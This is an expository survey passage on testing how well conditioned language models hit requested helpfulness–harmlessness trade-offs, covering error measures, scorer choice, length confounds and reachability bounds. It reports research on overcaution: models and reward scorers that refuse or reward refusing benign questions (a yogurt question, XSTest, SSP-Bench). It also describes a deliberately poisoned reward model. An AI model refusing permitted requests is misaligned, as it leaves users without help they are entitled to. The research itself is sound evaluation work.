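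For models that take weights, Lee and colleagues use a more suitable measure, the average weighted sum of the scores. It links results to requests because it weights each result's scores as the user requested. They also report the difference between the best and worst weighted sums, as a sign of whether the model serves all users equally well, but they warn that a model can make this difference small by ignoring the requested weights. Panacea, which builds the weights into the model's parameters, had a smaller difference than Bone Soups, which blends several trained models (1.25 against 2.00). But Panacea also had a lower average weighted sum (0.77 against 1.12).

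### Splitting the error in two

A Euclidean error of 0.14 could mean that the model moved too little in the requested direction, or that it changed something else. Chang and colleagues separate these two parts by comparing the requested movement with the actual movement. If s is the scores before the request, t the requested scores, and a the actual scores afterward, then the requested movement is t − s, the actual movement is a − s, and the remaining error is t − a.

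*Miscalibration* is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested movement:

miscalibration = |(t − a) · (t − s)| / ‖t − s‖²

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a movement, and the dot means multiplying the two movements quality by quality and adding the products. The *side-effect share*, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, as a fraction of the actual movement:

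side-effect share = ‖right-angled part of (t − a)‖ / ‖a − s‖

Suppose a model's responses average 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.70 for harmlessness, or (0.50, 0.70). A user who wants more helpfulness and the same harmlessness requests (0.70, 0.70) and gets (0.62, 0.58).

- The remaining error is (0.08, 0.12), so the *total error* is √(0.08² + 0.12²) = 0.144.
- Helpfulness should have risen by 0.20 and is still 0.08 short, so *miscalibration* is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40.
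- Harmlessness fell by 0.12 when it should have stayed the same. The actual movement was (0.12, −0.12), which has a length of 0.170, so the *side-effect share* is 0.12 / 0.170 = 0.71.

The side-effect share is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements. A share of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, where the wanted and unwanted changes are equally large, so it does not mean that 71% of the change was unwanted. The two parts also don't add up to the total error, because they have different denominators.

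Miscalibration is 0.40 whether helpfulness ends at 0.62 or 0.78, so the tester should also report whether the model fell short or overshot. The side-effect share is zero if the model moves in exactly the wrong direction, say from (0.50, 0.70) to (0.40, 0.70), although miscalibration is then 1.5. A model that doesn't move at all also has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1. The side-effect share is therefore only useful alongside miscalibration.

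### The text-rewriting experiment

Chang and colleagues applied these measures to rewriting text. They chose four qualities that a program can calculate: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for instance, depends on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Because the formulas are fixed, the researchers could be sure that an error came from the model and not from an unreliable scorer. They tested ordinary models that follow written instructions, not models trained to take target scores, and they did not measure helpfulness or harmlessness.

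The researchers took 64 texts from news articles, novels, social media and plot synopses, and made 32 requests for each, or 2,048 requests. Each request was to change three of the four qualities by between 0.1 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and leave the fourth alone. A program turned the numbers into instructions such as "make this slightly more formal", using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The researchers sorted the requested and achieved changes into the same bands before comparing them, so that models didn't have to guess the exact size of "slightly".

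Llama-3.3-70B, the largest Llama model tested, had a median error of 0.452. Choosing the level of each quality at random would have given 0.770, so the model's error was only about 40% lower. Its median side-effect share was the lowest of any model, at 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

Larger models came closer to making the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 for the one with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved. When the researchers asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, the model tended to make the text more formal as well.

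These two qualities often go together in ordinary writing, and requests that separated them were harder to meet. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.404 when both had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions. This is good evidence that tests should include unusual combinations. Sampling the original texts evenly made little difference to the results.

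### Prompting, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

The researchers then tried to reduce the errors of the 8-billion-parameter model in three ways. One was better prompts, which mostly helped with calibration. Adding specific editing instructions and leaving out the order to change nothing else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe with every prompt they tried.

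*Best-of-N sampling*, which generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the smallest error, was more effective. With four attempts, the small model's median error fell to 0.404 and its side-effect share fell to 0.673. That median error was lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce better responses than it usually did. But each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

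The *reinforcement learning* task was easier, with only two qualities, reading difficulty and formality, and each request was for a change in just one of them. Training penalised the model for its total error. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on new texts, and these are not comparable with the medians above.

| Model | Total error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
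| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training cut the total error by more than half and beat the best of 128 attempts, almost entirely through better calibration. The side-effect share rose slightly, but the untrained model's share was artificially low because it had returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. The trained model no longer did this.

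Penalising only one part of the error made the other part worse. When the researchers penalised only side effects, the side-effect share fell to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.463. When they penalised only miscalibration, the side-effect share rose to 0.366, and miscalibration was still worse than with the full penalty, at 0.542.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both qualities, which its training had not included. Before training, the side-effect share was 0.330 when the qualities had to move in opposite directions and 0.216 when they had to move together. After training, the difference between the two shares fell from 0.114 to 0.005, which they take as a sign that the model had learned to control the qualities more independently. But the difference shrank mainly because the share for the easier, same-direction requests rose to 0.322, while the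 share for opposite changes barely fell, to 0.317.

When asked to make one news story less formal, the trained model added so many adverbs and filler phrases that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. The formality score fell as requested, but as a side effect the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, even though the language had become more colloquial.

### Using the split for helpfulness and harmlessness

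The formulas work for any qualities with numerical scores, so a tester can use them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The figures from the rewriting experiment don't apply to these two qualities. Requests to raise two conflicting qualities together will probably be harder to meet than requests to raise one and lower the other, but a tester would have to check this for each model.

An answer to a question has no obvious starting point, unlike a rewritten text, which starts from the original. The model's average result on the same prompts at a default control setting is a reasonable substitute. The choice of starting point affects miscalibration and the side-effect share, but not the total error. In the worked example, the result (0.62, 0.58) missed the target (0.70, 0.70) by 0.144. Starting from (0.60, 0.60) instead of (0.50, 0.70) would raise miscalibration from 0.40 to 1.0 and the side-effect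 share from 0.71 to 1.0. Testers who compare two models should either use the same starting point for both or compare only total errors.

When a user asks to change both qualities, the side-effect share can also be high without any side effect in the ordinary sense. Suppose the user asks to go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.7) and gets (0.7, 0.5). The share is again 0.71, although the model changed nothing the user wanted to keep and only failed to raise harmlessness. The separate errors, 0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, describe this more clearly.

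Finally, the formulas give the same values for a rise in harmlessness as for a fall of the same size. If the worked example had ended at (0.62, 0.82) instead of (0.62, 0.58), all three figures would be unchanged. Yet a user who set 0.70 as a minimum for harmlessness would accept a score of 0.82 and reject one of 0.58.

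## Choosing test prompts and scorers

The same model can seem to hit or miss a target depending on the test prompts and the scorer. Suppose the target for (helpfulness, harmlessness) is (0.8, 0.9), and a model's responses average (0.8, 1.0) on benign prompts and (0.2, 0.9) on harmful ones. A tester who measures helpfulness on the benign prompts and harmlessness on the harmful ones gets (0.8, 0.9), which matches the target. A tester who measures both qualities on an even mixture of the prompts gets (0.5, 0.95), a gap of 0.30. No mixture of these prompts would give (0.8, 0.9), so the first tester has reported a balance that the model doesn't deliver.

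But separate prompt sets for helpfulness and harmlessness are common. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through REWARD CONSISTENCY* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The best model beat its starting model on 77.01% of the general instructions and gave harmless responses to 96.34% of the harmful requests. Neither figure measures how helpful the responses to harmful requests were, so a curt refusal counts the same as one that explains the danger and suggests something safer. Separate sets suit a user who has separate targets for benign and harmful prompts, but they can't be used to check whether a model meets a single pair of targets on both.

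### Scores from different control settings

A tester can also change a conditioned model's control setting between prompt sets, in which case the scores don't all describe the same requested balance. An early conditioned model from *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference this makes. It is a version of the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, trained to follow tags such as "Helpfulness:5", with similar tags for honesty and harmlessness.

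They first fine-tuned the model on responses labeled with their ratings, then trained it on pairs of responses to prefer the one with the higher weighted total. Each quality tagged in the request contributed −λ|p − c| to the total, where p is the response's rating, c is the requested rating and λ sets the strength of control. Each untagged quality contributed p. A user who sets only "Helpfulness:5" is therefore asking for a helpfulness of 5 and as much honesty and harmlessness as possible.

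The tags did change the responses. Requests for helpfulness from 1 to 5 produced average scores of 1.29, 2.12, 5.33, 6.87 and 6.92 out of 10, although the last step made almost no difference. The main results used the highest tag for each quality:

| Tag | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness:5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty:5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
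| Harmlessness:5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Headline result | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

For the headline result, the researchers scored each quality on its own prompt set, using the tag for that quality. In the notation for achieved trade-offs, they combined a₁(c) with a₂(c′), where c and c′ are different control settings.

One could defend the headline figure as the result of a system that sorts prompts by type and then sets the right tag, since Guo and colleagues point out that a single tag can't balance the qualities across all situations. The figure would then describe the model together with a sorter that made no mistakes in this test.

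When every prompt gets the same tag, the best average score is 6.71. Curry-DPO, a method without tags trained on the same data, also averages 6.71. On helpfulness and harmlessness alone, no tag averages more than 5.75, while Curry-DPO averages 5.96. These results don't show that the tags gave users a better balance than a model without tags would have.

The obvious test prompt combines "Helpfulness:5" and "Harmlessness:5". The training data included requests for one, two and three qualities in balanced proportion. But the appendix varies only one tag at a time, and the paper contains no average scores for a joint request for helpfulness and harmlessness. It contains one example, a question about hiding money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty both set to 5, the model listed ways to do it. When the researchers added "Harmlessness:5", the model warned that this was illegal and described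 legal ways to manage wealth. This is encouraging, but one response can't show how often the joint request works.

A better scorer would not have prevented the problem. Human annotators rated a sample of the same results, and their headline average was 7.56, close to GPT-4's 7.69. They could confirm each score without noticing that the scores belonged to different requests. All the scores in an achieved trade-off must therefore come from one control setting. They should also come from the same prompts, unless the user has set separate targets for different kinds of prompt.

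### Refusals that count as harmless

Giving refusals full marks for harmlessness is defensible in itself. The rubric in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rates the harm a response delivers from 1 to 5, and a refusal always gets a 1, the best score. Refusing a harmless question leaves the user worse off, but a separate helpfulness score can record that. Problems arise when developers train a model on this kind of harmlessness score, or when testers treat a good score as a sign of good judgement.

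Lee and colleagues checked their models with scorers that they had not used in training. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer from training rewarded this refusal, while the new one penalised it. Under the new scorers, the half of the front that favoured harmlessness got worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The original scorers alone would have shown a normal trade-off there.

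The problem did not appear on BeaverTails. A test like this one, with only harmful prompts, can't reveal it because refusing is the right response to every prompt.

The original scorers were small models trained on the crowdworker comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar fault in 54 small reward models they trained on the same data, some on only the helpfulness comparisons, some on only the harmlessness comparisons and some on both. They tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe requests that resemble them. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model scored the right response higher.

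| Training data | Model should refuse | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The scorer trained on harmlessness scored refusals above other responses nearly every time, whether or not the request was safe. With this scorer, a control that only makes a conditioned model refuse more will look like an excellent control of harmlessness.

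A scorer trained on both kinds of data does better, but it still gets more than a third of the safe requests wrong. To find out why, Tanwar and Atanasova examined the network's individual units, called *neurons*. They identified the tenth of neurons most active on each kind of data. The sets for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. Switching off the shared neurons in the scorer trained on both reduced its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one quality reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

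One experiment gives reasonable evidence that the two qualities interfere with each other inside the combined scorer, at least when it judges safety. The researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-quality scorer into the combined one. If these neurons only held information useful for both qualities, the two copies should have changed accuracy in the same direction. On harmlessness tasks they tended to change it in opposite directions, with an agreement of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks the difference was much smaller (−0.04 against 0.09). The models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and larger scorers may keep the qualities apart better.

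Newer and larger models also refuse questions unnecessarily. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher safety scores tended to refuse benign borderline questions more often (rank correlation 0.836). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but gave a substantive answer to only 78–84% of the benign questions.

Labeling refusal and harm separately makes these cases visible. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does this on XSTest and reports separate refusal rates for its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. A response that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, because the model may have misunderstood the request or changed the subject. A response can also be harmful despite containing refusal wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that the training data for safety classifiers almost never pair such wording with harmful content, and that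 the classifiers can be wrong when the two occur together.

Some scorers give scores that barely change with the requested balance. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) measured harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language. The average score was already 0.999 before training, because a polite response can be dangerous without being toxic. A model that followed every request for more or less harmlessness could still appear to ignore them all when scored this way.

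### Using the same scorer for training and testing

If one scorer both labels the training data and judges the results, the model may have learned that scorer's mistakes, and the test won't detect them. Guo and colleagues derived their tags from data rated by GPT-4, which also judged the final responses. *MINT* (2026) likewise uses one Llama model to score both the candidate responses for training and the responses in the evaluation. Using the same scorer keeps comparisons between methods consistent, but it doesn't show whether the improvements are real.

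In Lee and colleagues' test, the results of Rewards-in-Context, which writes the wanted scores into the prompt, depended heavily on its original scorers. When they scored its responses with the new scorers, it achieved much worse trade-offs than the methods that used reinforcement learning. They think this is because Rewards-in-Context trains a model to reproduce the behaviour of particular scorers.

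When a model takes target scores, a request for 0.9 refers to the training scorer's scale. Another scorer may give 0.7 to a response that the training scorer gives 0.9, without either being wrong. A tester can still use the new scorer to check whether higher requests produce higher results. To measure how far the results are from the requested scores, the tester must first score a common set of responses with both scorers and work out how to convert one scale to the other.

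Results sometimes change little under a new judge. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) used a Qwen model both to label training data and to judge how engaging solutions to maths problems were. GPT-4o then independently judged solutions to 500 problems, rating 96.8% of the trained model's solutions as engaging, compared with 84.2% of the base model's. The Qwen judge had found a similar improvement.

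Harmlessness probably needs an independent check more than most qualities. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared a Llama judge with a Qwen judge across many models. Their measurements of needless refusal correlated at 0.990, but their measurements of compliance with harmful requests correlated at only 0.356. Refusals are easy to identify, but there is no agreed definition of how much help makes a response harmful.

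A high score on a public benchmark for reward models does not establish that a scorer is reliable. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a strong reward model on 1,000 pairs of responses in which the harmful medical or financial advice was labeled as better. The original model never preferred the harmful response in their test. The fine-tuned model preferred it in 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs from fields that the training had not covered, such as law and home safety. Yet its overall score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to about 79, still above the 77.9 of another leading, unaltered model. Because Puri and Prakash trained the model to fail in this way, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary scorers are this bad.

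*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that developers who look only at benchmark performance may overlook poor calibration. A scorer can rank responses correctly even if the differences between its scores mean little, which matters a great deal if users will request specific scores.

### How length and repetition can look like a conflict

Even two qualities that hardly conflict can appear to do so if the trained models write badly. Tsoi and Dönmez discovered this while trying to predict, before training, whether a model could improve two qualities at once. They always paired helpfulness with another quality and took two measurements:

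- The *conflict rate* is how often the two qualities favour different responses in the training data.
- The *score correlation* shows whether the starting model's more helpful responses are also better on the other quality. They calculated it by having the model answer the test prompts and scoring each response for both.

A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that training can improve both qualities. The researchers tested this on seven pairs of qualities by training models with different weights on helpfulness. Verbosity appears twice in the table because they trained some models to write longer responses and others to write shorter ones.

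| Quality paired with helpfulness | Ratings from | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | 0.98 | At every weight |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | 0.91 | At every weight |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | 0.10 | At two of five weights |
| Verbosity (longer) | People | 22.6% | −0.16 | At one weight |
| Verbosity (shorter) | People | 77.4% | 0.16 | Never |
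| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0.85 | Never |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0.88 | Never |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0.81 | Never |

The predictions worked fairly well for the data that people had rated but failed for the data that GPT-4 had rated. The high correlations in the GPT-4 data suggested that both qualities would improve, but every model scored lower on the second than the model it started from.

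Repetition in the responses was a possible explanation. The starting model for the GPT-4-rated data wrote 234 words on average, while some of the trained models wrote more than 900, and over 95% of their responses repeated a sequence of four word fragments. The researchers had always selected the most probable next fragment, which can make a model repeat itself. They generated the responses again with a penalty for repetition and a ban on repeating any sequence of four fragments.

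With repetition under control, responses for the GPT-4-rated data became 59% shorter on average, and the scores for both qualities rose by about 0.13. One model, trained with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and the rest on instruction-following, had scored 0.375 and 0.395 on the two qualities, below the starting model's 0.430 and 0.515. With repetition controlled and no further training, it scored 0.546 and 0.536, above the starting model's 0.442 and 0.504. The same reversal happened at every weight for honesty and instruction-following. Truthfulness also rose but stayed below the starting model's score.

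On the human-rated data, the same change cut the length by about half but hardly affected the scores, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Tsoi and Dönmez can't say whether their reward model scored repetitive text too low or the new responses were better, because the wording and content had changed too. They recommend using an independent scorer to settle this, particularly since their own was trained on data that included both datasets.

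The two datasets also covered different qualities, and the researchers used a different starting model for each, so we can't conclude that AI ratings are always a poor basis for such predictions. The researchers do suggest that GPT-4's ratings followed length more closely than the human ratings did, which may have encouraged the long responses.

None of the seven pairs includes harmlessness. Xu and colleagues estimate that in 60% of the response pairs in the HelpSteer2 dataset, the preferred response is not better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their estimate relies on reward models, so any bias in those models affects it.

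Length is a likely source of such bias, because refusals tend to be short and helpful answers long. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* cites work from 2024 in which rewarding length alone produced most of the improvement in helpfulness that reinforcement learning usually brings. A scorer that favours long responses will underrate the helpfulness of refusals and exaggerate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

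### A procedure for testers

These precautions don't require a new kind of test, and a tester can add them to the grid of requests already described.

1. **Mix the prompts.** Include ordinary benign requests, benign requests that sound dangerous, borderline requests and clearly harmful ones. Run all of them at every control setting, and score every response for both qualities. Give the results for each group as well as the average, because the average depends on how many prompts of each kind the tester happened to include.

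2. **Use two independent scorers.** One should be the scorer from training, since the requests use its scale. The other should come from a different developer and, if possible, from different training data. Try both on a few responses with obvious answers first, such as a refusal to discuss yogurt and a polite explanation of how to sabotage someone's brakes. If the scorers disagree about which of two control settings is more harmless, the test hasn't settled the question.

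3. **Control for length.** Record the average length and the share of repetitive responses at each control setting, then generate the responses again with repetition under control. It also helps to compare responses of similar length. If a request for more helpfulness has no effect within a length band, the control may mostly be changing length. This comparison can be too strict, though, because a useful answer sometimes has to be longer.

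4. **Have people check a sample.** Draw responses at random from every group of prompts, and don't tell the raters which control setting produced them. If they reject the scorer's verdict on 10 out of 100 responses, its true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. Raters should also look at the responses on which the two scorers disagree most, but these don't belong in the estimate, because the tester picked them for being difficult.

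At least two people should rate each response in the sample. Human judgements of these qualities are noisy, so a single rater who disagrees with the scorer is weak evidence that the scorer is wrong.

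## Testing which trade-offs a model can reach

With suitable prompts and scorers, a tester can find out which trade-offs a model is able to deliver, whether or not anyone has requested them yet. There are two sets of trade-offs to estimate:

- The *base-reachable set* contains those that a tester can obtain by selecting among the base model's own responses, with a stated limit on how many to draw.
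- The *control-reachable set* contains those that the conditioned model delivers at some control setting.

A target can be in one set but not the other. If selection from the base model gives (0.8, 0.9) but no control setting does, the base model can produce suitable responses and the problem is in the training or the control. Testing only the conditioned model would not show whether suitable responses exist.

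### Selecting among the base model's responses

Chang and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to show that a small model could write better texts than it usually did. The same technique gives an estimate of the base-reachable set. For a target of (0.8, 0.9), it takes four steps:

1. Draw N responses to each test prompt from the base model, and score them for both qualities.
2. For each prompt, keep the response closest to the target. If 0.9 is a minimum for harmlessness, keep the most helpful response that meets it.
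3. Score the kept responses again with a scorer that played no part in the selection, and average over the prompts.
4. Repeat with a larger N until the gap stops shrinking or the budget runs out.

The second scorer matters more as N grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N makes it easier to find responses that exploit the selecting scorer's errors.

The result also depends on N, the number of draws. If a suitable response has probability q, the chance of finding at least one in N draws is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 1%, that chance is 15% for 16 draws, 72% for 128 and almost 100% for 1,000. A tester who stops at 16 will usually find none and wrongly conclude that the base model can't write such a response.

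Selection works best when the responses vary. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model whose response is a number y between 0 and 1. Its two rewards, 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)², conflict completely. Training on their equally weighted sum gives a model that always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on both rewards, so drawing more responses changes nothing. If another model answers 0 half the time and 1 the other half, keeping the best of four responses gives an average score of 0.94 on whichever reward the user prefers, but the model can never give the compromise answer. A base model that developers have already trained towards one compromise may therefore have a small base-reachable set.

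### Estimating the whole front from one sample

A tester doesn't have to repeat the selection for every target. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use only the base model's responses to calculate the best average reward that any training could achieve for a given KL divergence from that model. They reweight each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, as in the earlier example with three equally likely responses and a KL penalty.

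Their result also covers cases where the reward that training maximises differs from the one that the tester measures. A tester can therefore reweight by a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, then calculate the average of each quality separately:

average helpfulness ≈ Σ hᵢ exp(sᵢ/β) / Σ exp(sᵢ/β)

Here hᵢ is the helpfulness of response i and sᵢ is its weighted sum. Replacing hᵢ with the harmlessness score gives the average harmlessness, and varying the weights and β traces out the front. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, which used one reward at a time, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. They needed more responses when β was small, because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the sums.

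The researchers compared this limit with real methods on BeaverTails, using a seven-billion-parameter model and a safety reward. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 10,000, came close to the limit at every KL divergence they tested. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed far below it even after an extensive search for good training settings. A trained model's failure to reach a trade-off is therefore weak evidence that the trade-off was impossible with its base model.

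These comparisons need a good estimate of the KL divergence. The usual formula for best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it can greatly overestimate the divergence. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 when N is 1,000.

### Can training go beyond the base-reachable set?

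The conditioned model could reach trade-offs outside the base-reachable set. A response with a probability of one in 1,000 will appear in only 1.6% of sets of 16 samples from the base model, but training could make it common.

Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics and coding, where researchers measure *pass@N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) explains that models trained with reinforcement learning outperform their base models when both have few attempts, but the base models often catch up when both have many. This suggests that much of the training makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), for example, a trained version of Qwen3-4B solved 66.82% of a set of competition problems within 256 attempts, while its base model solved 68.33%.

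But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found changes in both directions. Most often, the success rate rose on a single attempt and fell within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. One Gemma model showed the reverse. Two versions of Qwen3, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code, moved in opposite directions on the same coding benchmark.

A large N can also make the base model look better than it is. *Primitives and Paths* points out that when there are few possible answers, a model will eventually give the right one by accident. The same can happen with a coarse grid of scores. A response may land in the high-harmlessness cell because the model misunderstood a dangerous question, and that is not a skill training can build on.

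### Sweeping the control settings

To estimate the control-reachable set, the tester runs the conditioned model at many control settings and plots the helpfulness and harmlessness achieved at each. The settings should cover the full range the model accepts, not only those that resemble the target. Where neighbouring settings give very different results, the tester should try more settings between them.

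If the target applies to the average and not to each response, the tester can also mix settings.

When a tester tries many settings and selects the one that comes closest to the target, the match is probably partly due to chance, because each result contains some noise. The tester should therefore measure that setting again on new prompts, as Jin and colleagues did with their personality settings.

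Gaps in a sweep may come from the method of control. In *PARM* (2025), two methods steered the same frozen seven-billion-parameter model between helpfulness and harmlessness. The older method, GenARM, left gaps between clusters of results, while PARM's results were spread more evenly and had a 14.1% larger hypervolume. A tester who had tried only GenARM might have blamed the language model for the gaps. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) then obtained a better front than PARM's with *MAVIS*, which trains a small model to predict each reward and uses the predictions to adjust the probabilities of the next word fragment.

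### How GenCtrl works

A sweep doesn't show how likely it is to have missed something. Cheng and colleagues address this with GenCtrl, a method and software toolkit that Apple released in January 2026. It treats the model as a black box and requires only that the scores have a minimum and a maximum.

The tester first specifies the starting prompts, the control inputs, the number of turns in the conversation and the scorer. For a conditioned model, the starting prompts can be ordinary test prompts and the control inputs can be its settings. The method then has four steps:

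1. **Divide the scores into bins.** Text consists of discrete fragments, so a model may never produce a score of exactly 0.7. The tester chooses a tolerance and asks only whether the model gets that close.
2. **Test one starting prompt.** Draw m control inputs at random, run the model on each and record which bins the responses fall into. These bins are the estimate of the *reachable set* for that prompt.
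3. **Repeat for k starting prompts.**
4. **Keep the bins that every prompt reached.** These are the estimate of the *controllable set*.

Strictly, a bin is controllable only if the model can reach it from every possible starting prompt. Testing a sample of prompts cannot establish this, so Cheng and colleagues count a bin as controllable if the model can reach it from at least a fraction 1 − α of the prompts.

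The first bound gives the number of responses per prompt. Suppose there are B bins, and the tester cares only about those with a probability of at least p. The chance that m responses all miss one such bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most B(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below a failure rate δ_R requires

m ≥ log(δ_R / B) / log(1 − p),

and m must also be at least B, since each response can fill only one bin.

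The second bound gives the number of prompts. A bin that the model can reach from fewer than 1 − α of the prompts will pass k independent tests with a probability below (1 − α)^k. Cheng and colleagues require this to be no more than ε × δ_C, where ε is the tolerated error in the controllable set and δ_C is the probability of exceeding it:

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α).

The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k. The exponent is k because the guarantee holds only if the first step succeeds for every prompt.

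### An example with 25 squares

Suppose a tester divides helpfulness and harmlessness into five ranges each, making a grid of 25 squares. With p at 0.05 and δ_R at 0.001, the first bound is log(0.001/25) / log(0.95) = 197.4, so the test needs 198 responses per prompt. With α at 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, the second bound is log(0.0025) / log(0.9) = 56.9, so the test needs 57 prompts. The total is 57 × 198 = 11,286 responses, and the confidence is 0.95 × 0.999^57, or about 90%.

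A failure rate of 0.001 per prompt may look needlessly strict, but the table shows what happens when the tester relaxes it.

| Failure rate per prompt | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 122 | 6,954 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 153 | 8,721 | 54% |
| 0.001 | 198 | 11,286 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 243 | 13,851 | 94% |

If each prompt is allowed a 0.05 chance of an incomplete result, the chance that all 57 results are complete is only guaranteed to be at least 0.95^57, or 5.4%. Multiplying by the other 0.95 lowers the joint guarantee to about 5%, which is too low to be useful. Reducing the allowed chance from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the joint guarantee to 90% but requires 62% more responses.

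These figures are lower bounds on the chance of success. Cheng and colleagues tested the first bound on a model with four billion parameters. The bound gave a target of 104 responses, but about 40 were enough.

The example's p of 0.05 is too high for the guarantee to cover all 25 squares, since at most 20 can each have a probability of at least 0.05. If a model spread its responses evenly, each square would have a probability of 0.04, and the guarantee would cover none of them. Lowering p to 0.01 fixes this but requires 1,008 responses per prompt, or 57,456 in total. For qualities that are expensive to measure, Cheng and colleagues suggest using fewer bins, perhaps only "safe" and "unsafe".

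A single response is also enough to count a square as reached. If each response has a 0.01 probability of landing in a square, at least one of 198 responses will land there 86% of the time. The tester should therefore record how often the model hit each square and which settings it used.

The final step can be too strict. Cheng and colleagues say that it never excludes a square that belongs in the controllable set, but it can when α is above zero. For example, a square that the model can reach from 99% of prompts meets the 90% requirement, yet it has only a 56% chance of passing all 57 tests. Reporting the share of prompts that reached each square would be more informative, because the final step excludes a square reached from 56 of 57 prompts as well as one reached from only 3.

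Finally, the grid classifies individual responses, but an achieved trade-off is an average, so the square that contains a model's average may hold none of its responses. The paper's appendix has a version for averages, but by its formula, measuring a single average to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence takes about 1,500 responses at each setting. That version also returns one box around all the averages, so it wouldn't reveal a gap in the middle.

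### The formality experiments

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. They did not test helpfulness and harmlessness. Another model wrote the opening prompts, and a neural network scored the stories. If a story missed the requested level, the researchers gave the model the story's score, told it whether the story was too formal or too informal, and had it try again, for up to five turns. They used 61 opening prompts and 204 requests for each, or 12,444 conversations per test, for 95% confidence.

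Without examples in the request, none of the three models reached every level of formality within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. With five example sentences of known formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached every level, but SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, reached only 57% of the range.

Of the two successful models, Qwen3-4B followed the requests more closely, with a median error of 0.09. In one conversation, it was asked for 25.65% formality and first wrote a sentence about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%. After feedback, it wrote one about being fed up with the rain, which scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31% in another conversation, it scored 99.72% on its first attempt and between 99.62% and 99.64% on the next three, as it changed a few words at a time.

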